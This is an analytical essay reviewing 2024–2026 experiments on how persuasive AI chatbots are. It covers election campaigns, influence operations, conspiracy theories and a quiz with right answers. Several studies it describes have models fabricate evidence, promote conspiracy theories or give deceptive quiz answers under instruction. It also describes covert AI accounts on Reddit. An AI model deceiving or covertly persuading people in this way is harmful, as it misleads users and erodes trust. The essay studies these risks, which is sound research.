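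Showing the advertisement once costs about 5 cents, and its effect in the experiment was also 5 pp. If a share *r* of that effect survives, the cost is:

*$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × r) = $1 ÷ r*

If 1% of advertising's experimental effect carries over outside the laboratory, persuading one voter costs $100. At the experts' median estimate of 14%, it costs about $7. Advertising becomes cheaper than all three chatbot methods once slightly more than 2% of its effect carries over, even if chatbots are just as effective outside the laboratory as in it. Chatbots are probably less effective outside it, since the people recruited through Meta seemed less willing to engage than those on Prolific.

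However, the $7 figure is hard to believe for a whole campaign. *Midterm ad spending overtakes the 2024 presidential race* (Rijo, 2026) reports a forecast of $11.6 billion for advertising in the 2026 midterms, which would buy more than 1.6 billion votes at $7 each. Opposing advertisements cancel out and each repetition adds less, so $7 could still be right for the first showing of a good advertisement. We can't tell from these estimates which method is cheaper.

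The conclusion about scale is more secure. Prolific has about 110,000 American users, and conversations with all of them would win about 5,500 votes. Showing the paid Meta offer to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, if the response rate held. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods, but expected the risk to grow as more people used them. In the same team's experiments, chatbots have since become more persuasive than campaign videos. This lowers the cost of persuading each voter, but does not make people more likely to start a conversation.

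### Could the midterm results reveal AI persuasion?

Tadepalli concludes that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world, citing low response rates and the results of the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, most of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans lost badly. If AI messages had been changing minds, Tadepalli argues, there should have been a late swing towards the party using them, which the polls would have partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats.

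The spending figures do not measure whether the advertisements worked. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that the total was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 elections and that Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the advertisements. The total was still only about 1.6% of forecast spending on all midterm advertising. Spending was also accelerating. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) had counted $137 million by mid-October.

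More importantly, an AI-generated advertisement is a fixed message, and the large effects in experiments came from conversations. Using AI mainly makes a video cheaper to produce, so there was never much reason to expect these advertisements to outperform conventional ones, which hardly move opinions of candidates either. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. James Talarico, one of the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes, won his Senate race in Texas, but the result alone doesn't show whether or how the deepfakes affected his margin.

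Polling errors are not much more informative. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, calculates that Democrats beat their polling averages from the final three weeks by 3.5 points. The typical miss since 1998 is about 2.8 points. Morris attributes most of the 2026 error to the models pollsters use to predict who will vote, because the people they interviewed looked politically representative.

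Polling errors of that size could easily obscure an effect of AI persuasion. Suppose every voter in a state received an AI text in the last week, 1.7% replied, and each person who replied became 13 percentage points more likely to support the candidate, about the effect a chatbot had on support for a policy in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues. Support would rise by 0.22 points, and the gap between the candidates would change by at most 0.44 points, about a sixth of the typical polling error.

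Polls would also have picked up any persuasion that happened before they were taken. Someone who changes their mind in September gives the pollster their new opinion in October, so the poll and the result still agree. Persuasion could create a gap only if it happened after the final polls, and late news or a wrong guess about turnout could create one too. The political scientist Costas Panagopoulos told Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, that a gap between polls and results can have more than one source.

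Tadepalli is therefore right that nobody has shown that AI persuasion mattered in the midterms. The results count against the most dramatic predictions, in which AI messaging would win the election for the party that spent most on it, but they provide almost no evidence about effects of a few tenths of a point.

A campaign could find out more by running an experiment on the people who reply. It could randomly give half of them a persuasive AI and the other half one that only answered questions about how to vote, then survey both groups. With about 1,600 people in each group, the experiment would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 5 pp difference in support. In the example above, 17,000 people replied, so a modest response to the survey would be enough.

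### Influence operations

Tadepalli finds a similar absence in covert foreign propaganda. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on groups in Russia, China, Iran and elsewhere that used ChatGPT for this purpose. The first report described five operations, none of which scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

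This is good evidence that those operations failed, but they used 2024 models and mostly posted short public messages. They seem to have failed for lack of an audience, as the campaign texts did. The sample is also skewed because OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and crude ones are probably easier to catch.

Tadepalli says from personal experience that bot accounts are easy to find on social media and that none seems to persuade anyone, but the bots people notice are the clumsy ones. In the Zurich researchers' covert Reddit experiment, however, the AI accounts seem to have persuaded unpaid users very effectively. They had no trouble finding listeners, because the forum is for people who want their opinions challenged. The experiment suggests that AI persuasion can work outside a paid study once someone is willing to engage.

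### Two cautious assessments

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results but argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, expects these obstacles to limit persuasive AI for the foreseeable future, whether someone uses it to win votes or to help people stop smoking.

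The response rates above all fit the point about attention, but the point about existing views is only partly right. In the *levers* study, people who initially disagreed moved more than average. Views of well-known presidential candidates were much harder to shift, though they did move.

Linch, writing for Forethought, rates current AI systems as less persuasive than the typical professional because they have had no visible real-world impact. With moderate uncertainty, Linch gives more weight to this general impression of real-world effects than to the experiments.

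Whether that inference holds depends on the definition of persuasion. If persuasion means changing the mind of someone who is listening, low real-world impact is weak evidence about skill, because even a brilliant persuader would have little impact if 98% of people ignored them. The experiments are then the better guide. Linch's definition also includes winning attention and building relationships, so being ignored counts as a failure of persuasion. On that definition, Linch's lower ranking is reasonable.

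### People who ask a chatbot for advice

Getting people's attention may be less of a problem for a chatbot they already use, because no campaign has to draw them into a conversation if they ask about the election themselves. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans turned to AI for election information in 2026, and that some chatbots recommended candidates.

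The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who asked Claude how to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from reaching the second round of the mayoral election. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council. Unlike someone interrupted by a campaign text, this voter wanted help with a decision. People who seek such help may be unusually easy to influence.

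In Caucus AI's May 2026 survey of 1,892 registered voters, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, only 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles. But 15% is almost nine times the 1.7% who answered the campaign's texts. If everyone in that 15% had one conversation that moved them 4 points towards the same candidate, about the larger of the two American effects that Lin and colleagues found, average opinion among all registered voters would shift by 0.6 points.

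That would require the chatbots to favour the same candidate and argue for them, which their developers normally try to prevent. Competing products could also favour different candidates, so that their effects cancel out. Some persuasion may happen anyway, since models often used persuasive techniques in the conversations Poungpeth and colleagues simulated, though that study did not measure whether opinions changed.

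Willing users also have to discuss the subject often enough to be persuaded, and in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues they rarely discussed it. A voter who asks which candidate to choose is both willing and already discussing the subject. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured how often people follow such advice when they vote.

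## Does an AI persuade better when it argues for the truth?

An AI that is allowed to invent evidence moves undecided people about as far towards a false conclusion as towards a true one. But true conclusions have an advantage when people already know something about the subject, or when the AI can make only accurate statements.

The truth advantage is how much further a persuader of a given skill moves people towards true claims than towards false ones. To measure it, researchers need conclusions they know to be true or false, and they must randomly assign the side the persuader takes. Experiments on conspiracy theories and quiz questions come close to meeting these conditions. The political experiments cannot meet them, because nobody can mark a policy such as abolishing the electoral college as correct or incorrect. In those experiments, researchers can only check whether the claims within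 an argument were accurate and whether accuracy affected how well it persuaded.

### Arguing for and against the same theories

Early results on conspiracy theories suggested that an AI can persuade people of the truth. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo talked to 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. But the model always argued against the theory, so the experiment didn't test whether it could have strengthened belief just as easily.

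*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the prompts for both sides allowed the chatbot to make up evidence. Conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes, and people rated their confidence again at the end.

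The researchers chose undecided people because, if they had compared talking believers out of a theory with talking sceptics into one, any difference could have come from the kind of people involved. They used no control group because earlier experiments had found that people who chat with an AI about something else hardly change their minds about the theory. They also had an automated system check the theories. It rated 91% as false and 2% as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

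The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it. The interval for the difference between these effects runs from 1.0 points in favour of the truth to 4.0 points in favour of the conspiracy theory, so any average advantage for the truth in this setting was tiny.

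The averages don't show that large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against. Of these people, 16% moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for. The AI seems to have persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, and a smaller number to give one up almost entirely. The scale may explain part of this, because people started at 55 out of 100 on average, so more of them had room to fall by 40 points than to rise by 40.

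People also thought slightly better of the AI that misled them. They rated the strength of its arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the AI that argued against the theory, and said it told them more that they had not heard before. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and slightly more after the misleading kind. This may be partly because they had picked theories they found half credible, so the misleading AI agreed with their suspicions while the other AI challenged those suspicions.

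### The same test on other models

In the second experiment, Costello and colleagues used the standard version of GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards. The fourth experiment used newer models from four developers. The table gives the average change in belief, in points, and the share of checkable pro-theory claims that an automated fact-checker scored below 40 out of 100.

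| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o, with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

Claude was somewhat better at promoting theories and Gemini at debunking them. Averaged over the three newest models in the table, promoting raised belief by 20.1 points and debunking lowered it by 20.3, so the rough balance found with GPT-4o held for more persuasive systems too. The newer models wrote about twice as much per conversation as standard GPT-4o, which fits the evidence that claim density matters.

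Of these three models, Claude told the fewest falsehoods and raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model that fabricates most will be the most persuasive.

The fourth model, GPT-5.2, received the same instruction to promote the theory and the same permission to invent evidence, but it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14.0 points among people whose chatbot was supposed to raise it, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly won't argue for conspiracy theories. The experiment did not test how consistently GPT-5.2 would behave this way if someone kept trying different prompts.

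### An instruction to stay accurate

A small change to its prompt made GPT-4o much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. In the third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues removed the permission to invent evidence and told the model to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Promoting a conspiracy theory then raised belief by 4.6 points, down from 11.9, while debunking worked about as well as before. Debunking's advantage over promotion grew from about 1 point to more than 6.

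The instruction reduced the rise in belief in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations in which the model should have promoted the theory, it did not really try. It often started by setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points on average. In the rest, the model argued for the theory less convincingly, and belief rose by about 7.6 points, 64% as much as with standard GPT-4o. Weaker arguments therefore account for roughly 4.3 points of the total 7.3-point reduction, and conversations in which the model did not make the case account for roughly 3.0, although Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the model changing sides.

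The researchers recruited participants separately for each experiment, and those in the third were about ten years younger on average than those in the second. Differences between the participants could explain some of the change, but they are unlikely to be the main cause, since people who were generally harder to persuade would also have resisted debunking.

An accurate model could still mislead people to some extent. A persuader can truthfully say that the CIA once gave LSD to citizens without their knowledge, and leave the listener to infer that something similar is happening today. Researchers call this use of true statements to create a false impression "paltering". In the quarter of promoting conversations with the highest accuracy scores, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. A fact-checker checking each statement separately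 would find little to object to in many of these conversations.

### Undoing the damage

Everyone who had talked to a chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory then read a notice that it might have used false information. They then had a second conversation, in which another AI rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. The second experiment gave a similar result. One participant's confidence that the government uses "chemtrails" to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the conversation with GPT-4o, then fell to 10% after the correction.

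These results show that the new beliefs were easy to reverse within minutes. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen to someone misled by a chatbot at home, who would probably get no warning or point-by-point rebuttal. We also don't know how much of the reversal came from the rebuttal and how much from learning that the first AI had been told to mislead. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against the theory also had a corrective conversation, and their belief in the theory remained lower, so the procedure doesn't simply undo whatever the previous chatbot achieved.

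### What people would post

Arguing for the truth worked much better when Costello and colleagues measured what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, each person wrote a mock social media post about their theory before the conversation and another afterwards, and said how likely they would be to share it. Five language models rated which side each post took.

After people talked with an AI that debunked the theory, the proportion who would probably share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. When Claude, Grok and Gemini promoted the theory, the proportion willing to post in its favour rose by 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was clearly distinguishable from chance. Yet these models had changed private belief about as much when promoting the theory as when debunking it.

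People may be more careful about what they share publicly than about what they privately suspect, because spreading a false story can damage their reputation. Debunking made people less willing to share the theory even when it had not reduced their belief in it. The posts were hypothetical, though, because the researchers did not want people to publish conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues report that when the models followed their instructions, debunking changed posts about three times as much as promotion did. They also report a ratio of 28 for the whole sample, but that figure includes GPT-5.2's many refusals to promote anything, so it is weak evidence of how audiences respond to the truth.

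### A quiz with right answers

Conspiracy theories are hard to check in the middle of a chat, so a better test of whether people can resist falsehoods uses questions they may be able to answer for themselves. The quiz that Liu and colleagues used to compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet with paid humans had ten questions, each with two possible answers, and 888 people took it. There were three kinds of question:

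- Trivia, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia.
- Questions with one invented answer, such as whether the Incas or the non-existent "Shiamesh" lacked a written language.
- Short-term forecasts, such as whether the S&P 500 share index would rise.

One group took the quiz alone. For everyone else, a persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for successful persuasion. The quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful. Claude's prompt described the quiz as a game in which it was fine to lie, and Claude made up explanations to support wrong answers. For example, it told one person that Darwin had sailed on the *Endeavour*, not the *Beagle*, and that people mix up the ships because he wrote about beagles.

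People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of answers right. The last column shows the difference from that figure.

| Persuader and aim | Chose the suggested answer | Answered correctly | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, truthful | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Human, truthful | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude, deceptive | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Human, deceptive | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

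The first two columns differ because of the forecasting questions. Nobody knew the answers to these when people took the quiz, so the persuaders had to rely on recent trends or their own judgement, which could turn out to be wrong.

Compared with taking the quiz alone, Claude's truthful advice raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points and its deceptive advice lowered it by 15.1. Human persuaders changed accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction. People followed Claude's advice 88.6% of the time when it was truthful and 45.7% when it was deceptive, but most would have chosen the right answer without any advice.

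A simple model shows how both patterns can occur together. Suppose 40% of people know the answer to a question and can't be talked out of it, while the other 60% guess. Half of the guessers are right, so 70% of people answer correctly, as in the group without a persuader. A truthful persuader can only help the 30% who would have guessed wrong, and a deceptive one can only mislead the 30% who would have guessed right. Claude's results would then mean that it won over 12.2 of the first 30, or 41%, and 15.1 of the second 30, or 50%. The truth would have had no advantage among people who didn't know the answer, and all the protection against deception would have come from people who did.

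In practice, some people half remember an answer and can still lose confidence in it. This may explain why, in the follow-up experiment, another model, DeepSeek v3, changed accuracy about twice as much when it was deceptive as when it was truthful. It lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8% when deceptive and raised it to 83.6% when truthful. Accuracy also had far more room to fall than to rise, because three-quarters of the answers were right to begin with.

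### A larger lead over humans when lying

Claude's lead over the human persuaders was 10.3 points when both were deceptive and 3.5 points when both were truthful. That could mean that AI is especially good at making false answers sound right. The gap may also arise because truthful humans already got people to choose the correct answer 85% of the time, which left Claude little room to do better, as Liu and colleagues point out. Leaving out the easiest questions didn't show which explanation is right. Claude's truthful lead shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant, while its deceptive lead stayed close to 10.

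*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a direct test of the truth advantage, which was larger for human persuaders than for language models. The advantage appeared only when persuaders argued for their claims. When people saw just a bare hint, they were as likely to move from a true claim to a false one as the other way round. Persuaders were least successful when they argued for claims they knew to be false.

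This may be because a bare hint gives people nothing to examine, whereas an argument for a false claim has to include reasons, some of which will conflict with what the listener knows. A language model may lose less persuasiveness than a person in these cases because it can produce a plausible supporting detail for almost anything, while a person who has to invent a story about Darwin's ship in a few seconds will often do it badly.

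### Learning to distrust the persuader

People became more resistant to Claude as the quiz went on. Its advantage over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and fell by roughly 1 point with each question after that. The decline came mainly from deceptive advice. The share of people who accepted Claude's wrong answers fell by 1.6 points per question, or about 14 points from the first question to the tenth, while the drop for correct answers was too small to distinguish from chance. DeepSeek lost influence in much the same way, but the humans did not.

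To find out why, Liu and colleagues looked at people who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while an AI argued for the wrong one. These people had presumably noticed that the AI was unreliable. Afterwards they followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Noticing that a human persuader was unreliable made almost no difference.

This suggests that a persuader who lies about things people know will lose influence over what they believe about things they don't know. But Liu and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and people who catch one lie may catch the next simply because they know more than others. The comparison with human persuaders makes that less likely to be the whole explanation, because knowledgeable people should have resisted them too. Claude and DeepSeek also repeated the same phrases much more than the humans did,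 so some of the lost influence may come from people tiring of their style.

The quiz gave people better practice at spotting deception than most everyday conversations would. On average, half of its advice was deceptive, and much of it concerned familiar facts. People would have far fewer chances to catch a chatbot that answered ordinary questions correctly for months and misled them on only one subject.

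### More persuasive settings, less accurate claims

In the *levers* study, the settings that made AI more persuasive usually made it less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations and score each for accuracy from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

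The information prompt reduced the share of claims that were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this prompt, compared with 78% with the others. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o also had an accurate share 12.5 percentage points lower than the August 2024 version, which was less persuasive. Using a reward model to select replies made the open models more persuasive but reduced their accurate share by 2.2 percentage points.

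The 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations. A person in one of these 500 conversations read nearly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation. They also read about 16 accurate claims instead of five, so they may have both learned more and been misled more.

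Bigger models were not reliably more accurate. Among the open models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way, larger ones were more accurate. But in one experiment, over 30% of the claims made by the commercial model GPT-4.5 were inaccurate, about the same share as for a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. The share was about 13 percentage points lower for the much older GPT-3.5.

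### Did the false claims do any of the persuading?

Persuasive settings could produce more false claims because false claims persuade, or because a model that has to produce many claims quickly gets more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. When they told Llama-3.1-405B to use made-up information, it was 0.7 percentage points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all the conditions in the study, a higher number of inaccurate claims was not associated with more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

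The fabrication test is weak evidence about the effect of fabrication, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. At 20 claims per conversation, that is one extra false claim in every two conversations. The model either failed to follow the instruction most of the time or had already been getting many things wrong. In Anthropic's 2024 study of single messages, by contrast, the most persuasive prompt allowed the model to invent facts and sources.

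Still, it makes sense that lying would add little to arguments about policy. People on both sides of a debate over privatizing a public service can find plenty of true facts to support their position. Someone arguing that the moon landings were faked has far fewer, which may be why telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it so much less persuasive when it promoted conspiracy theories.

### Can people spot an inaccurate claim?

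People in the contest with expert humans could barely tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. After each conversation, they rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up", and this rating had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was also linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

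Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Across the groups of conversations, the number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the total number of claims explained 89%. If inaccurate claims had no persuasive effect, leaving them out of the count should have improved the prediction.

This evidence has limits. People gave one rating for the whole conversation, and someone who noticed a wrong figure might have taken it for an honest mistake. Errors in the automated fact-checking would also move the correlation towards zero. Nobody assigned the persuaders a level of accuracy, so the models that made more false claims may have been more persuasive for other reasons. Even so, a correlation of 0.05 gives little sign that people noticed false claims as they read.

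How much false information people received therefore depended mainly on which persuader they met. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human groups, and others were far less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend less on its audience than on the companies that build the models and the people who use them.

### Why the results differ

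People's ability to check a claim as they hear it seems to matter a great deal. Anyone who remembers that Darwin sailed on the *Beagle* can immediately reject a false answer about the ship's name. But a conspiracy theory may rest on an obscure document or an engineering detail, and a policy argument may rest on a statistic from another country. Few people could verify these during a conversation, even if they suspected something was wrong.

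The choice of participants also affects the size of the truth advantage. The quiz included people who knew the answers, while the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues left out everyone who firmly rejected or firmly believed the theory they had in mind. The near-zero truth advantage was therefore measured only in undecided people. It could be larger in the whole population, because people who firmly reject a theory would probably be the hardest to mislead, but committed believers may be just as hard to talk out of it.

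The amount of evidence available for the true side may matter as well. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested debunking within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events by 7.0 and 7.5 points, compared with chats about an unrelated topic. That is less than the 11 to 13 points by which GPT-4o reduced belief in mostly older theories, although the participants also differed.

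Almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker at the time, and in those conversations the AI used less evidence and more often advised people not to draw conclusions yet. More was known about Kirk's killer, but the effect was hardly any larger, so the comparison only weakly supports the idea that debunking works better as facts accumulate. It also shows that an honest persuader can have some effect by pointing out how little anyone knows.

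The experiments differ most clearly in what the persuader was allowed to say. GPT-4o was about equally good at promoting and debunking conspiracy theories when it was allowed to lie, but more than twice as good at debunking them as at promoting them when it was told to be accurate. In the political experiments, nearly all the models were given neither permission to lie nor an instruction to be accurate, and they still made many inaccurate claims. Not asking a model to lie is therefore a weak safeguard. Nobody has yet tested how much less persuasive the models in those experiments would be if they had to be accurate.

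## Would a limit on persuasion protect true claims or weaken their advantage?

A limit on persuasion protects true claims if it holds back false ones more, but it weakens the advantage of true claims if it holds back both equally. Reading speed limits both equally, since people read a false statistic as fast as a true one. Readers' knowledge of the subject mainly limits false claims, which are more likely to contradict something they already know.

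### A model with two curves

We can measure a persuader's skill, *s*, by how many percentage points it would move people towards a false claim if persuasion had no limit. Suppose true claims are easier to argue for, so the same persuader would move people 1.5 times as far towards a true one. Without a limit, true claims have an advantage of 1.5*s* − *s* = 0.5*s* percentage points, which grows as persuaders improve.

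Now suppose that no persuader can move people more than 30 pp towards any claim. A persuader with a skill of 20 reaches that limit when it argues for the truth, but moves people only 20 pp towards a falsehood. More skill then helps it only when it argues for falsehoods. At a skill of 30, the truth advantage disappears because true and false claims both reach the limit.

If false claims have a lower ceiling of their own, say 18 pp, the advantage of true claims instead rises to 12 pp and stays there, however good persuaders become.

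| Skill | True claim (ceiling 30) | False claim (ceiling 30) | Truth advantage | False claim (ceiling 18) | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 18 | 12 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 18 | 12 |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 18 | 12 |

Real curves would probably bend gradually instead of stopping dead, but the advantage would still shrink under a shared ceiling.

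The model assumes that true claims start with an advantage. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, undecided people moved about as far towards false conclusions as towards true ones when the AI could lie, so true claims had no advantage for a shared limit to reduce. The newer AI models that followed their instructions had larger effects in both directions, so neither effect showed any sign of levelling off.

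### When false claims gain ground but rarely win

Many decisions depend on whether people accept a claim, not on how far their confidence has moved. Suppose people's confidence in a false claim follows a bell curve with a mean of 30 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and they accept the claim once their confidence reaches 50. At first, about 2% accept it. If no persuader can raise anyone's confidence by more than 10 points, only people who start at 40 or above can reach 50, so at most 16% will accept the claim. If the limit is 30 points, up to 84% could accept it. Such a limit is therefore useful only if it is low.

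A limit on persuasion would also protect whatever people already believe, true or not. A true claim that started at 30 out of 100 would be stuck at 16% acceptance too. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people's initial answers to 30 questions about science, logic and probability were right 49% of the time. Stopping them from changing their minds would have preserved slightly more errors than correct answers.

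### The quiz in log-odds

The quiz by Liu and colleagues lets us compare two levels of persuasive skill, if we treat Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more skilled than the paid humans. People followed the humans' truthful advice 49.8 percentage points more often than their deceptive advice. With Claude, the gap was 42.9 points. Greater skill helped deceptive advice more than truthful advice, which looks like the effect of a limit on persuasion that applies to both.

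However, percentages are a poor measure of persuasive force near 100%, where there is little room left. Log-odds avoid this problem. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

*log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))*

A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 90% chance 2.20 and a 99% chance 4.60. Going from 90% to 99% is therefore a slightly larger step in log-odds than going from 50% to 90%, and the scale has no upper limit.

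| Persuader | Followed truthful advice | Followed deceptive advice | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 49.8 | 2.35 |
| Claude | 88.6% | 45.7% | 42.9 | 2.23 |

The gap hardly changed in log-odds, and the margin of error on the change is roughly 0.3 either way. If Claude's greater skill had raised both rates by the same amount in log-odds, the gap in percentage points would still have fallen to about 45.1. That fall accounts for 4.7 of the 6.8 points lost, so most of the narrowing happened because truthful compliance was nearing 100%.

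Both measures are useful. For someone who cares how many people end up with the right answer, the percentages are the relevant measure, and by that measure the advantage of truthful advice did shrink.

### Taking out what people already knew

People who took the quiz alone already favoured right answers over wrong ones by 40.4 points (70.2% to 29.8%), so neither gap is purely a truth advantage.

To correct for this, we can measure how far each persuader moved people's accuracy from the solo score, in log-odds. We use accuracy instead of compliance because the persuaders' "truthful" forecasts were sometimes wrong. The solo score of 70.2% has log-odds of 0.86. With Claude's truthful advice, accuracy rose to 82.4%, which has log-odds of 1.54. The difference is 0.69, calculated from the unrounded log-odds.

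| Persuader | Push towards right answers | Push towards wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

The humans and Claude pushed people almost equally towards right and wrong answers, with differences far smaller than the margin of error. After accounting for what people already knew, arguing for the truth gave neither persuader a noticeable advantage. DeepSeek pushed harder towards wrong answers, but its quiz had questions on finance and conspiracy theories instead of forecasts, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

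Deceptive advice persuaded fewer than half of the people who received it, but on these figures a stronger persuader could overcome the head start of 0.86 that people's knowledge gave the truth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had a deceptive push of 0.65. A push about a third stronger would have reduced accuracy to 50%, and nothing in the quiz shows a ceiling that would prevent this.

Liu and colleagues suggest that future studies use questions that people answer correctly about half the time, so that accuracy has equal room to rise or fall. The first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* came close to this by testing GPT-4.5 on questions people felt unsure about. The model persuaded them 82% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer and 76% when it argued for a right one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This fits the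 idea that what people already know provides most of the truth's protection.

### When distrust helps the truth

Distrust could also make the limit on persuasion lower for false claims than for true ones, but only if people learn which persuaders to distrust. The third experiment in the same series tested this with 203 students who discussed five questions with a language model. On the first four questions, the model always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with the others. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of.

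| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answers | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Students did not see them | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

Students who saw the correct answer after each conversation became much harder to mislead if the model had a bad record. Without that feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference. In politics, history or personal advice, people may not find out who was right for years, if ever.

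Feedback also made a persuader with a good record more dangerous. After giving four correct answers, the model talked two-thirds of the students out of the right answer to a fifth question. Judging a persuader by its record gives little protection against one that is honest until lying is useful.

### Persuaders on both sides

In public arguments, people often hear from both sides. If the effects of opposing arguments add up, two equally skilled persuaders will together move people towards the truth by the truth advantage. In the model with a shared ceiling, this advantage is 10 pp at a skill of 20. At a skill of 30 it is zero, so people keep the beliefs they started with.

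In an influential essay, *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", meaning it is stronger in the hands of people who are right. He considered violence, rhetoric and moving documentaries symmetric, because they work equally well for either side. A health agency can film a smoker dying of lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film someone whose cancer came from asbestos. If both hire good film-makers, Alexander expects the films to be equally convincing, so the side with the truth wins only by luck.

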